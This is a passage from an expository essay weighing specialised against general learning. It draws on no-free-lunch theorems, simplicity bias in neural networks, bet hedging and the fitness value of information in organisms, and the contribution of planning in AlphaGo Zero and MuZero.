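Lattimore and Hutter call this result "extremely weak", since the whole gain may come from one trivial labelling. They give a more useful result for a learner that always picks the simplest labelling consistent with what it has seen. When the learner sees labels for only a small share of a large set of items, its error rate is at most about twice the complexity of the true labelling divided by the number of labels seen. If the true rule takes 1,000 bits to describe and the learner sees 100,000 labels, it will mislabel at most about 2% of the rest, leaving aside some constants. The learner has to calculate Kolmogorov complexity, which no computer can do, but compression programs can approximate it.

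The learner also needs varied examples. Lattimore and Hutter describe the sixteen binary numbers from 0000 to 1111, each labelled with its first digit. A learner that sees only the first eight, all labelled 0, adopts the simplest rule ("always 0") and gets every remaining number wrong. If coin tosses decided which examples it saw, it would probably find the right rule. A preference for simplicity can fail even on a very simple problem if the examples are too alike.

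Wolpert doesn't dispute the mathematics, but he replies that Lattimore and Hutter assume a particular distribution of problems, and that his theorems allow some learners to do better under such an assumption. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) supports a similar view, that a learning method can be justified relative to a chosen model of the world but no model is justified absolutely. Lattimore and Hutter call their bias universal because it favours no particular kind of structured problem. The bias still depends on the reference machine, however, as Leike and Hutter's results on universal intelligence showed. The proof therefore establishes that a general learner can do well if the world favours simple problems, but whether the world does favour them is a question for experiments.

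### Evidence that real data are simple

A neural network is a program with many numbers that training adjusts until the program's outputs fit the data. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* that real data are mostly simple and that neural networks are biased towards simple patterns. If both claims are right, one kind of network could do well on many unrelated problems.

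Goldblum and colleagues first compressed two large data sets with bzip2, a common compression program. A compressed file and its decompression program can together reproduce the original, so their combined size is an upper limit on the original's Kolmogorov complexity. A collection of Amazon reviews compressed to 393 megabytes, compared with 837 when it was randomly shuffled first. For speech recordings, the figures were 8.36 and 9.69 gigabytes. They calculate that the chance of random text compressing this well is less than one in 10^1,292,913,987, but this only rules out pure noise, and nobody expected the data to be that. The shuffled versions are a better comparison because they have the same contents in a different order, and they show that the reviews have much more structure than the recordings.

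The no-free-lunch theorem for learning concerns the labels of items rather than the items themselves, so Goldblum and colleagues also used trained networks to compress the labels of several data sets. For most of the sets, the compressed labels and the network together took up much less space than the original labels.

Goldblum and colleagues then looked for a preference for simplicity in networks applied to data they were not designed for. Convolutional networks are designed for images, in which neighbouring pixels are related. The researchers gave them tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and advertising clicks, turning each column into a pixel. Neighbouring pixels were now unrelated, but the networks still learned to predict the labels well. A mathematical bound based only on how far the trained networks could be compressed accounted for most of this success.

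The results for language models are more mixed than the summary suggests. GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, gave exponentially lower probability to number sequences that needed longer formulas, and this preference for simplicity was stronger in its larger versions. But GPT-3 had already been trained on a great deal of human text. To separate the effect of training, Goldblum and colleagues had versions of the older GPT-2 generate sequences of 100 zeros and ones, and measured the length of the shortest block that yields each sequence when repeated. The average was 98.36 for random sequences and 98.00 for the smallest GPT-2 before any training. That difference is tiny, though with 100,000 sequences from each source it is very unlikely to be due to chance. After training, the average fell to 60.81 for the smallest version and was 46.34 for the largest. In this test, nearly all of the preference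 for simplicity came from training.

In another experiment, which bears more directly on specialisation, Goldblum and colleagues averaged the outputs of a small image network, GoogLeNet, and a larger one, either ViT or Swin. GoogLeNet does well on small collections of images such as CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, while ViT and Swin do better on the much larger ImageNet. The researchers added a penalty for relying on the larger network, so that the combination would rely more on GoogLeNet whenever GoogLeNet fitted the data.

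| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GoogLeNet | 93.8% | 75.2% | 69.8% |
| ViT | 72.0% | 48.1% | 81.1% |
| Swin | 74.7% | 64.2% | 83.6% |
| GoogLeNet + ViT | 93.9% | 72.0% | 81.1% |
| GoogLeNet + Swin | 93.8% | 75.4% | 83.2% |

The combination with Swin comes within half a percentage point of the better component on every dataset. The combination with ViT loses about three points on CIFAR-100. The networks for CIFAR and ImageNet were trained separately, so these results show that one recipe can suit all three datasets, but not that one trained system can. Running two networks also takes more computation than running one.

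Goldblum and colleagues also calculate how well test results predict a model's later performance when the model is chosen automatically from a great many specialists, as the dispatcher does in the earlier example. If the best of 100 million models is chosen by testing them all on 20,000 held-out examples, there is a 99% probability that its error on new examples will be less than 3.4 percentage points above its test error. This guarantee is compatible with Wolpert's theorem. If labels were random, all 100 million models would get about half the test wrong, and the winner would get about half of any new examples wrong too. The bound would still hold, but the dispatcher would have no good specialist to choose.

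These experiments make it much less plausible that the equal-weights assumption describes real problems. Goldblum and colleagues call several of the experiments proofs of concept and say they can't be sure the pattern holds for all data sets and models. The data sets are probably also a selected sample, because people mostly publish data sets that they expect someone to learn something from.

### Tasks that defeat a given learner

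In another version of the theorem, for every learner there is a task on which it fails and another learner succeeds. This version doesn't use an average, so changing the weights doesn't affect it. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot, 2020) studies results of this kind for programs that predict a sequence of zeros and ones, one digit at a time. A program succeeds if it gets every digit right from some point on.

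Suppose a program always predicts a repeat of the last digit and starts by guessing 0. If each digit is the opposite of its prediction, the sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and the program is wrong every time. A second program that always makes the opposite prediction to the first gets this whole sequence right, but it never learns to predict an endless row of zeros. Belot calls the second program an "evil twin" of the first and proves that a program and its evil twin never succeed on the same sequence.

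A third program can learn everything that either twin can. It starts with the first twin's rule and switches rules after every mistake. But the same trick defeats this program with the sequence 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 and so on. A program with a longer memory could learn that sequence as well, but another sequence would defeat it. Belot proves that for any predictor, there is another that learns everything the first one does and more, so no predictor is the best.

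Occam's razor doesn't remove the problem, because the sequence that defeats a predictor is nearly as simple as the predictor. A computer can generate it with the predictor's own program and a short instruction to reverse each output. Greater generality therefore requires greater complexity, at least for predictors that a computer can run: a predictor that can learn every sequence up to a given complexity must have a program of about that length.

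Belot also compares the numbers of successes and failures. After any finite run of digits, a predictor makes no further mistakes on exactly one continuation, the one it predicts. There are only as many finite runs as there are whole numbers, so each predictor succeeds on a countable set of sequences and fails on an uncountable one, which is a larger kind of infinity. But most of the failures are on sequences that no computer program could produce. If both the predictor and the sequence have to be computable, both sets are countable, and Belot needs a subtler notion of size to say that failure is more common. The countable set on which a predictor succeeds can also include every sequence that eventually repeats itself, and those might be all the sequences its user will ever care about.

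### What follows for specialised and general systems

Under the theorems, no method, narrow or broad, has an advantage without assumptions. A specialist therefore needs favourable assumptions too, although Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem to argue for specialisation. The searcher who always starts at A, for example, specialises in functions with a 1 at A. With equal weights, this searcher needs the same 11/7 tries as everyone else, and gains only if A is more likely to be a 1.

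A repeated version of the three-point game shows how a general method can outperform a specialised one. Suppose the probability that A is a 1 is either 0.75 in every round or 0.25 in every round. The searcher doesn't know which, but sees all three scores after each round. The A-first specialist needs 1.27 tries on average in the first case and 1.92 in the second. An adaptable searcher counts how often A is a 1 and moves A to the front or back of its search order accordingly. After enough rounds, it needs about 1.27 tries in the first case and 1.46 in the second. As in the earlier coin-guessing game, adapting wastes some tries at first but saves tries later if the specialist's assumption is wrong.

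This advantage depends on the probability staying the same from round to round. If a coin toss reset it to 0.75 or 0.25 before every round, the count would be useless, and both searchers would need 11/7 tries on average.

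## Learning and sensing in changing environments: bacteria, flies and birds

Living things have the same options as the searchers in the three-point game: they can specialise in one environment, or carry the equipment to notice which environment they are in and respond to it. Biologists can compare these options by fitness, the number of surviving offspring each individual leaves per generation. The equipment also has a fitness penalty, because an organism that uses energy on a sensor or a brain has less left for reproduction.

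### Growth and the average logarithm

The rewards that Legg and Hutter's agents collect add up, but a population's yearly growth factors multiply, and this changes which agent does best. Suppose a plant population triples in a wet year and shrinks to a quarter of its size in a dry one, and half of all years are wet. A wet year and a dry year together multiply the population by 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. After a century with fifty years of each kind, the population is less than a millionth of its original size, even though its average yearly multiplier, (3 + 0.25)/2 = 1.625, is well above 1.

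The population's size after many years is its starting size times all the yearly multipliers. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, and by the law of large numbers, the average term over many years is almost certainly close to its expected value. The long-run growth rate is therefore the average logarithm of the yearly multiplier. In base 2, the unit is the bit, and a population that grows by 1 bit a year doubles every year. The plants' growth rate is (log₂ 3 + log₂ 0.25)/2, or about −0.21 bits a year.

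This reasoning assumes that good and bad years affect everyone at once. In *The fitness value of information*, Bergstrom and Lachmann contrast drought, which affects a whole population, with predation, which mostly strikes members of a herd separately. If half the plants stood in wet spots and half in dry spots every year, the population would grow by a factor of 1.625 each year after all.

The mathematics comes from gambling. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who hears the results of baseball games over a private wire while he can still bet on them at even odds. Suppose the wire is right 90% of the time. He maximises his expected fortune by betting everything on each game. After 20 bets, his expected fortune is about 127,000 times his stake, but he has an 88% chance of being broke.

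Kelly's gambler maximises the expected logarithm of his fortune instead. With this wire, he bets 80% of his money each time, so a correct tip multiplies his total by 1.8 and a wrong one by 0.2. If 18 of the 20 tips are correct, he ends up with about 1,570 times his stake. Kelly shows that in an endless game this gambler will almost certainly overtake anyone who always bets a different fraction, and then stay ahead.

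The result depends on whether the gambler can reinvest his winnings. Kelly says that if he can't, and his wife lets him bet one dollar a week, he should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return. Complete specialisation can therefore be the best policy when rewards add up, but lead to ruin when they multiply.

### Hedging without any information

Donaldson-Matasci, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2010), in a longer paper with the same title as Bergstrom and Lachmann's, apply Kelly's mathematics to organisms that must commit to a form before they know the year's conditions. Suppose wet and dry years are equally likely, and each plant develops into a wet type or a dry type before the season starts. A plant that matches the year leaves four offspring, and a mismatched plant leaves none.

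| Share of wet-type plants | Multiplier in a wet year | Multiplier in a dry year | Average multiplier | Long-run growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 4 | 0 | 2 | Extinction |
| 90% | 3.6 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.26 bits |
| 75% | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.79 bits |
| 50% | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 bit |

The average multiplier is 2 in every row, so comparing averages would show no difference between the populations. But the half-and-half population doubles every year, while the pure specialist dies out in the first dry year. The specialist has only one chance in 1,024 of lasting ten years, and its average is high because in that one case it grows more than a millionfold.

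Biologists call this strategy bet hedging. Each plant is a specialist, and half of them die every year, but the population can cope with either kind of weather. The seeds of desert annuals similarly germinate over several years, so a single drought can't kill them all.

If wet years have a probability *p* other than one half, the best share of wet-type plants is *p*. Surprisingly, this doesn't depend on how many offspring the matched plants leave. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues give an example in which one type leaves 7 offspring in its own environment and the other leaves 3.5, and the best shares still equal the probabilities of the two environments. The growth rate with the best shares is

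growth = (average log₂ of matched fitness) − H(E).

The first term is the growth rate of a population with perfect information about the coming environment. H(E) is the entropy of the environment, a measure of uncertainty defined as −Σ *p*(*e*) log₂ *p*(*e*), summed over the possible environments *e*. Two equally likely environments have an entropy of 1 bit. Matched plants leave four offspring, so perfect information would allow growth of 2 bits a year, and uncertainty reduces this to 1 bit.

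### A cue that is right nine times in ten

Now suppose that early rain or its absence predicts the year correctly 90% of the time, and all the plants get the same cue. The best response is for 90% of them to develop into the predicted type and 10% into the other. The population then grows by a factor of 3.6 when the cue is right and shrinks to 0.4 of its size when the cue is wrong. Its long-run growth rate is

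0.9 × log₂ 3.6 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.4 = 1.53 bits a year.

If every plant followed the cue, the population would quadruple in most years but die out the first time the cue was wrong, which would happen in the tenth year on average.

The cue adds 0.53 bits to the growth rate, but sensing it may reduce the number of offspring each plant has. If the sensor reduces every plant's offspring by a fraction *c*, it multiplies the population's yearly growth factor by 1 − *c*. This loss cancels the gain when 1 − *c* equals 2^(−0.53), or about 0.69, so sensing helps only if it reduces offspring by less than about 31%.

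The figure of 0.53 bits is also the mutual information between the cue and the environment, which is the amount by which the cue reduces uncertainty about the environment. That uncertainty is 1 bit without the cue and −(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) = 0.47 bits with it.

| How often the cue is right | Mutual information | Highest cost at which sensing pays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 bits | 0% |
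| 60% | 0.03 bits | 2% |
| 75% | 0.19 bits | 12% |
| 90% | 0.53 bits | 31% |
| 99% | 0.92 bits | 47% |
| 100% | 1 bit | 50% |

A cue that is right 60% of the time helps very little, so a population whose sensor uses a lot of resources would do better to drop it and rely on bet-hedging.

### Why mutual information is the limit

In this example, the value of the cue equals the mutual information. In general it can be lower but never higher, whatever the fitness of each type in each environment. The proof compares two populations. Population A sees the cue and responds to each cue *c* with some mix of types. Population B can't see the cue. Its members divide at random, so that a share *p*(*c*) of them does what A would do after cue *c*, where *p*(*c*) is how often that cue occurs.

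Bergstrom and Lachmann give an argument for a rough limit. Whenever the cue is *c*, at least a share *p*(*c*) of B does what A does, so B's multiplier is at least *p*(*c*) times A's. A's advantage that year is then at most log₂(1/*p*(*c*)) bits. Averaged over all cues, this limit equals the entropy of the cue. If the cue identifies the environment perfectly, its entropy equals the mutual information, which completes the proof. For unreliable cues the limit is too high. For example, a coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit but gives no information about the weather.

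Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues prove the tighter limit. A compact way to reach it is to look at B's offspring after a particular environment *e* and let *q*(*c*|*e*) be the share whose parents behaved as if the cue had been *c*. A's multiplier divided by B's is then *q*(*c*|*e*)/*p*(*c*), so A's average advantage is

Σ *p*(*c*, *e*) × log₂[*q*(*c*|*e*)/*p*(*c*)],

where *p*(*c*, *e*) is how often the cue and the environment occur together. For each environment, the shares *q* add up to 1, like the shares of wet-type and dry-type plants. By the same mathematics as in bet hedging, the sum is largest when the shares match the true frequencies, that is, when *q*(*c*|*e*) equals *p*(*c*|*e*), the frequency of cue *c* in environment *e*. With *p*(*c*|*e*) in place of *q*(*c*|*e*), the sum is the mutual information. The best population without a cue grows at least as fast as B, so no cue can add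 more than this.

### Cues that are worth less than their information

Mutual information does not measure relevance. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues point out that the time of sunrise on Mars contains as much information as the time of sunrise on Earth, but is useful to hardly any species on Earth.

A relevant cue also adds less to growth if mistakes are mild. In another of their examples, the first type leaves 5 offspring in its own environment, the second leaves 3 in its own, and a mismatched individual of either type leaves 1. If the two environments are equally likely, the best population without a cue has 62.5% of the first type and grows by 1.31 bits. With a perfect cue it grows by 1.95 bits, so 1 bit of information adds only 0.65 bits of growth.

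A cue has no value if it never changes the best response. In this example, the population does best with the first type alone whenever the first environment has a probability above 5/7. Suppose the probability is usually 90%, and the cue moves it to either 85% or 95%. The first type alone is still best in both cases, so any resources used to sense the cue are wasted.

*Informations in models of evolutionary dynamics* (2015) shows that the limit applies to the cue in the environment, not to what a single individual perceives. Suppose the rain cue is right 90% of the time and each plant independently misreads it one time in ten. A plant's own reading is right only 82% of the time and carries 0.32 bits of information. But if every plant follows its own reading, 90% of them develop into the type the cue predicts. That is the best mix, so the population still grows by 1.53 bits, with the misreadings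 serving as a hedge against a wrong cue. *When unreliable cues are good enough* (2013) shows more generally that differences between individuals' cues within a generation make the cues less reliable without affecting their value.

More information may also bring diminishing returns. *Information and fitness in two-state systems* (2025) finds that when the frequencies of each environment and each type are fixed, more information always means faster growth, but each extra bit adds less than the one before.

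In theory, information can't lower an organism's fitness if gathering it uses no resources, since the organism can behave as if it didn't have it. *Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial* argues that when gathering information does use resources, it may not be worthwhile. *The value of information gathering in phage–bacteria warfare* models this trade-off in phages, viruses that infect bacteria. Phages that gather information compete with phages that follow the best fixed strategy and release 15 new viruses from each cell they burst. The information gatherers drive the others out if they also release 15, but lose if gathering information reduces their number to somewhere between 12 and 13, a reduction of between 13% and 20%.

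### Sensing and random switching in bacteria

Bacteria hedge too. In the gut bacterium *E. coli*, a few cells spontaneously switch to a slow-growing state in which they can survive antibiotics, and later switch back. Experiments have not found that these cells sense the antibiotic. A bacterium that senses its surroundings can switch when they change, but it has to maintain the sensor all the time. A colony whose cells switch at random needs no sensor, but some of its cells are always in the wrong state, and after each change it has to wait for its few well-suited cells to multiply.

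A simple growth model shows when each strategy wins. Suppose each environment lasts τ hours on average, and well-suited cells grow faster than the others by Δ per hour. Sensing cells respond to a change at a rate of *h* per hour, and their sensor lowers their growth rate by *c*. For the colony without sensors, the best rate of random switching out of a state is 1/τ, or about once per environment. The cells should also switch more often into states that suit the environments most likely to come next. Sensing beats this strategy if

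*c* < [1 + ln(Δτ/2) − ln(1 + Δ/*h*) + I] / τ,

where ln is the natural logarithm and I is the entropy of the sequence of environments, which measures how hard it is to guess the next one. The next table gives the highest affordable cost for Δ = 1 and *h* = 10. If well-suited cells grow at a rate of 1 per hour and the others don't grow at all, the cost is a percentage of the growth rate.

| Average duration of an environment | Two environments that alternate | Five environments in random order |
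| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 hours | 25% | 39% |
| 100 hours | 4.8% | 6.2% |
| 1,000 hours | 0.7% | 0.9% |

Sensing therefore works better when the environment changes often and unpredictably and the cells can respond fast. Random switching works better when changes are rare, because a sensor is a constant burden but only helps after a change. In the repeated three-point game, adapting was useless if the probabilities changed every round. In the bacterial model, by contrast, adaptability isn't worth maintaining when the environment is too stable.

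The formula assumes that environments last long enough for the best-suited cells to take over. If environments change very quickly, it can be best not to switch at all. Known bacteria seem to fit the model. They have sensors for things that change every few tens of generations or faster, such as the available sugars, while *E. coli* may rarely meet antibiotics in nature. But direct evidence of how often it does is scarce, so this explanation is plausible but doesn't test the model.

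### Which kinds of change favour learning in flies

A sensor is useful to a bacterium because evolution has already fixed the response to each signal, whereas an animal that learns discovers during its own life what a signal means. Whether a changing environment favours learning depends on the kind of change. Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019), in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, report a consensus among theorists that the predictability and timescale of change matter, and add that "change" can mean very different things in different models.

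Suppose a fly has to lay its eggs on one of two fruits, and only one of them is good for the larvae in any generation. If orange is the good one in 90% of generations, an inborn preference for orange is right 90% of the time. If experience indicates the good fruit only 80% of the time, a fly that learns from it does worse than one with the inborn preference, even though the environment changes. If orange is good in only half of all generations, the inborn preference is right 50% of the time, and learning is better.

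Dunlap and Stephens (2009), in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, note that there were "few hard facts" about how learning evolves. They bred populations of fruit flies for 30 generations and separately varied how consistently the same choice was best and how reliably a fly's experience indicated the best choice. The effect of each factor depended on the other, and some kinds of change favoured learning while others selected against it.

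They later ran a 40-generation experiment with quinine, a bitter chemical that flies avoid. In some populations, odour reliably signalled quinine and colour didn't. These flies evolved to learn better about odours and worse about colours. Learning ability can therefore become specialised, so that flies learn easily only from the kind of signal that was useful to their ancestors.

Because the experimenters controlled the conditions, these results are good evidence that the pattern of change caused learning to evolve. However, nobody can repeat the tests on the same flies. Dunlap's laboratory, Cognition on the Wing, says on its website that it lost its evolved populations when it shut down during the pandemic.

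There is also some evidence from nature. In a wild population of fruit flies sampled over three years, the descendants of flies caught in spring consistently learned better than those of flies caught in autumn, although both grew up under the same laboratory conditions. The difference must therefore be at least partly inherited. This fits the idea that seasons select for and against learning, but the comparison is observational, and spring and autumn differ in many ways.

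### The fitness cost of learning

Mery and Kawecki (2002), in *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, bred flies for 51 generations under conditions meant to favour learning. Flies left more offspring if they remembered which of two egg-laying surfaces had contained quinine and avoided that surface hours later, when the quinine was gone. From about the fifteenth generation, the selected populations were clearly better at this than before.

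*The quick are the dead* reports that flies bred for improved learning lived shorter lives and that their larvae competed less well. According to *Constitutive and Operational Variation of Learning in Foraging Predatory Mites*, the competitive disadvantage appeared when food was restricted. Larvae don't lay eggs, so they could not use the ability for this task until they were adults. The drawbacks therefore seem to come from having the ability and not just from using it.

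Kolss and Kawecki found the same trade-off in flies that had adapted to poor food, as the mite paper also reports. These flies survived better on it and developed faster, but they had become worse at learning. Since selection for learning reduced competitive ability and selection for coping with poor food reduced learning, the cost is unlikely to have been an accident of one breeding experiment.

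The results for other species are less consistent. *The quick are the dead* reports that male worms selected for learning survived less well but fathered more offspring, while large-brained guppies tended to have fewer young but survived better among predators. In *What are the costs of learning?*, parasitic wasps became fast learners within 10 generations of selection. The researchers compared them with unselected wasps on lifespan, fat reserves, body size, eggs and offspring, and found only modest trade-offs. The fast learners' brains were no larger than those of unselected wasps.

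It is also uncertain why learning has these drawbacks. They may arise because energy used by nerve cells is not available for growth. But *Nematode mind* warns that learning and survival can be negatively correlated for other reasons, for example if the same gene affects both without any competition for energy.

Most animals are only moderately good learners, and *Quantitative genetics of learning ability and resistance to stress in Drosophila melanogaster* offers three possible explanations. Selection may not favour better learning, populations may lack the necessary genetic variation, or the disadvantages of better learning may outweigh the benefits. A lack of variation is unlikely for these flies and wasps, since their learning improved within a few dozen generations at most in the breeding experiments, but the experiments don't show which of the other two explanations is right.

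Learning can also be useless, even in an environment complex enough to need it, if the animal can't apply what it has learnt. *Drosophila rely on learning while foraging under semi-natural conditions* shows that fruit flies can. Flies in a greenhouse were more attracted to the smell of apple or orange if they had previously found good food with that flavour. The effect was small but similar to the one in laboratory boxes. The experiment doesn't show that the flies leave more offspring as a result.

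*The quick are the dead* reports that pheasants that were slow to reverse a learned association survived longer in the wild than quick ones. Reversing an association is close to what adaptability means, so this result counts against the view that adaptable animals always do better. It is only a correlation, though, and the researchers didn't measure how much energy fast and slow learners used.

To apply the break-even rule from the plant example, researchers would need to measure both the loss and the gain in growth rate in the same population. *The Physics of Life* (2025) suggests doing this with adapted chemostats, vessels with a continuous flow of nutrients in which researchers can control the environment and measure how fast microbes grow.

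### Brain size and introduced birds

People have released birds in many places where the species didn't previously live, and some of these populations survived. Sol, Duncan and colleagues (2005), in *Big brains, enhanced cognition, and response of birds to novel environments*, analysed records of 645 introductions of 195 species and found that species with larger brains for their body mass tended to establish themselves more often. The researchers accounted for how closely the species were related and for the effort behind each introduction, since releasing more birds can also improve the chance of success.

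This is closer to a test of adaptability than a comparison of birds in their native habitats would be, because the introduced species had not evolved in their new homes. But researchers couldn't assign brain sizes to species, and people didn't choose at random which birds to release. Sol and colleagues also used reports of new behaviours in each species as a measure of cognitive ability. They then applied path analysis to check whether the correlations fit a proposed causal chain from brain size through innovation to success in a new place. Path analysis can make one causal explanation more plausible than another, but it can't exclude unmeasured causes.

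Results from other animals are mostly similar. *Smart Moves* found that amphibians and reptiles with relatively large brains were more successful after people moved them to new places, and it cites the same pattern in mammals. The pattern held in six of seven regions, but in Australasia smaller-brained species did better, possibly because food is scarcer there and a large brain uses a lot of energy. That would fit the fly experiments in which the drawback of learning appeared when food was short, but the explanation is a guess made after seeing the data.

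The link is weaker for some groups and some kinds of colonisation. In a review of island animals, *How to behave when marooned* cites a comparison of 40 species of crows and ravens in which brain size did not predict the ability to colonise islands. These species are closely related, so their brain sizes may vary less, which would make a link harder to detect.

*Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds* (Sayol, Maspons and colleagues, 2016) examines whether variable environments cause large brains to evolve. It combines the brain sizes of more than 1,200 species with satellite measurements of how much plant growth varied over time. Species in more variable environments tended to have larger brains. The paper's reconstruction of bird evolution is consistent with brains evolving to be larger after a species moved into more seasonal regions, but it also considers the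 possibility that the brains were already large when the species arrived.

Later work supports the second possibility in many cases. According to a press release on Birding Wire, the biologists Fristoe and Botero found that large brains helped birds survive in variable habitats but had often evolved in stable ones. A trait can therefore make an animal adaptable without having evolved for that purpose. Botero acknowledges that brain size is an imperfect measure of cognition, which includes learning, innovation and perhaps planning.

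Not all birds in variable habitats have large brains. *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats* gives grouse as an example. They live through hot summers and cold winters in the same places as larger-brained birds, but have relatively small brains.

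## When planning ahead pays: board games and simulated prey

Researchers can switch planning on and off in a computer program, which they can't do in a bird, and measure the difference. Planning makes programs far stronger at Go and chess. In many other tasks, a well-trained habit does nearly as well as planning, and planning with a poor model can make performance worse.

### Planning and habit

An agent plans when it uses a world model to simulate the results of possible actions before taking one, like the two-step planner on Legg and Hutter's slide. It acts from habit when it uses a learned policy to go straight from an observation to an action. An agent can also use a world model when it isn't choosing an action, by practising on simulated experience to improve its policy (Zhu, 2026, *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*). A habit can therefore contain the results of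 a lot of earlier planning. It may even contain a world model, as Richens and colleagues prove for agents that are competent over long horizons.

Acting from habit takes about the same amount of calculation for every decision, while the calculation needed for exhaustive planning grows exponentially with the number of steps. With four possible moves at each step, there are 4,096 sequences of six moves and about 268 million sequences of fourteen, so a planner has to leave most of them out.

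### Tree search guided by a neural network

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind (2017) introduced as a program that learned Go purely by playing against itself, uses a neural network to choose which sequences to examine. The network takes a position as input and gives two outputs, a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. As Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the program builds a tree of possible continuations by repeating three steps:

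1. Starting from the current position, it follows the move with the highest value of Q + U at each point until it reaches a position it hasn't evaluated. Q is the average evaluation of the positions examined so far beyond that move. U is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has tried it.
2. It adds the new position to the tree, and the network evaluates it.
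3. It goes back along the path, adding 1 to each move's N and updating each Q with the new evaluation.

The bonus first directs the search to moves the network favours, then shrinks as the search tries them. When the search ends, the program chooses its move according to how often the search tried each one.

For example, suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.7 and move B a probability of 0.3. Evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, and untried moves have a Q of 0. To keep the arithmetic simple, U is exactly P/(1 + N).

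| Simulation | Q + U for A | Q + U for B | Move tried | New evaluation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | A | −0.2 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.30 | B | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.55 | B | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.40 | B | |

The network alone would have played A. After four simulations, the search has tried B three times and A once, so it now favours B.

The search also produces the training data. In self-play, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds. Training then brought the network's move probabilities closer to those from the search and its evaluations closer to the actual game results, so the network learned to favour moves that the program had first found by planning. The next round of searches used the improved network.

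### How much search adds in AlphaGo Zero

Silver and colleagues also tested the network without search, by always playing its most probable move. They rated the programs on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points corresponds to winning about 75% of games. Every program had five seconds per move.

| Player | Elo rating |
| --- | --- |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
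| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |

Search adds 2,130 rating points. Taken literally, this means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program, though no one could confirm that figure by direct play.

The network alone is also close to AlphaGo Fan, which did search and ran on 176 graphics processors. The network trails by 89 points, which means it would win about 37% of their games. It could play this well without looking ahead because it had learned from 29 million games in which the program did look ahead. The 2,130 points therefore measure only the value of search during play, not what search contributed to training.

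Go is also unusually well suited to planning. The rules are built into the program, so it can compute exactly which position follows from each move, and only its evaluations of those positions can be wrong.

### Where planning helps in MuZero

MuZero, a later DeepMind program, searches in much the same way but isn't given the rules of the environment. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), MuZero learns an abstract model and searches with that. The model predicts rewards, values and promising actions, but not what the board or screen will look like.

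In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) measured separately how much search contributes during training and how much it contributes afterwards. They tested versions of MuZero on eight tasks, including Go on a small board, Atari games, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and controlling simulated bodies. They scaled the scores so that an untrained network gets 0% and the full MuZero gets 100%.

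| What the agent uses tree search for | Median score |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing (it looks one step ahead in training) | 46.7% |
| Computing what the network should learn | 68.5% |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both of these, and choosing actions in the final test | 100% |

Search during training adds about 44 points, and search in the final test adds about 10, or 7.4 in a separate comparison. Only small-board Go and Acrobot, in which the agent swings up a two-jointed pendulum, benefited strongly from search in the final test. In these comparisons, every version gets the same number of training steps, but a version that searches needs much more computation per step.

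Agents that searched only two steps ahead in training still learned fairly good policies, even for Go and Sokoban. Hamrick and colleagues suspect that many popular test environments require less reasoning than people assume, so deep planning may have added little partly because of the tasks chosen.

When trained agents searched with up to 625 simulations per move instead of the usual 10 to 50, their median score fell by 4.7 points. The drop was clear in Minipacman, a small maze game in which ghosts hunt the player. Errors in the learned model were a likely cause, but replacing the model with an exact simulator raised the median score by only about 2 points.

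Breadth-first search tries every action instead of following the network's suggestions. In Sokoban, trying each of the five actions once and choosing the one with the best estimated value worked much worse than acting from habit. The agent had little experience of actions it rarely took, so its value estimates for them were poor, and a single overestimate was enough to make it choose badly.

Planning was also a weak substitute for adaptability. Hamrick and colleagues trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on a new kind of maze. Search with the learned model raised scores very slightly up to 125 simulations and lowered them beyond that. Search with an exact simulator helped more, especially after training on few mazes, but scores levelled off far below those of agents trained on the new kind of maze.

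### Newer results on thinking before acting

As with AlphaGo Zero, search still improves the play of programs that know the rules. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports an Elo rating of 1,658 for a chess network alone and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, which take an estimated five seconds or less on a single consumer graphics card. Increasing the searches from 10,000 to 100,000 added only 137 points. A much smaller network, trained to imitate the large one, reached 2,873 with 100,000 searches, while the large network reached about 3,114 with 10,000. In this case, using the better network raised the rating more than searching ten times as much.

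*Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that adding a ready-made tree search at test time also strengthened game-playing agents trained by a different method.

Extra thinking time also brings diminishing returns in games with hidden information. In Fog of War chess, players can see only part of the board. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) tested the program Obscuro against copies of itself that had half as much time, with 10,000 games per match. Doubling the time from 1/16 to 1/8 of a second per move gave a score of 56.4%, while doubling it from one second to two gave 53.7%. The gain fell from about 45 Elo points to about 26.

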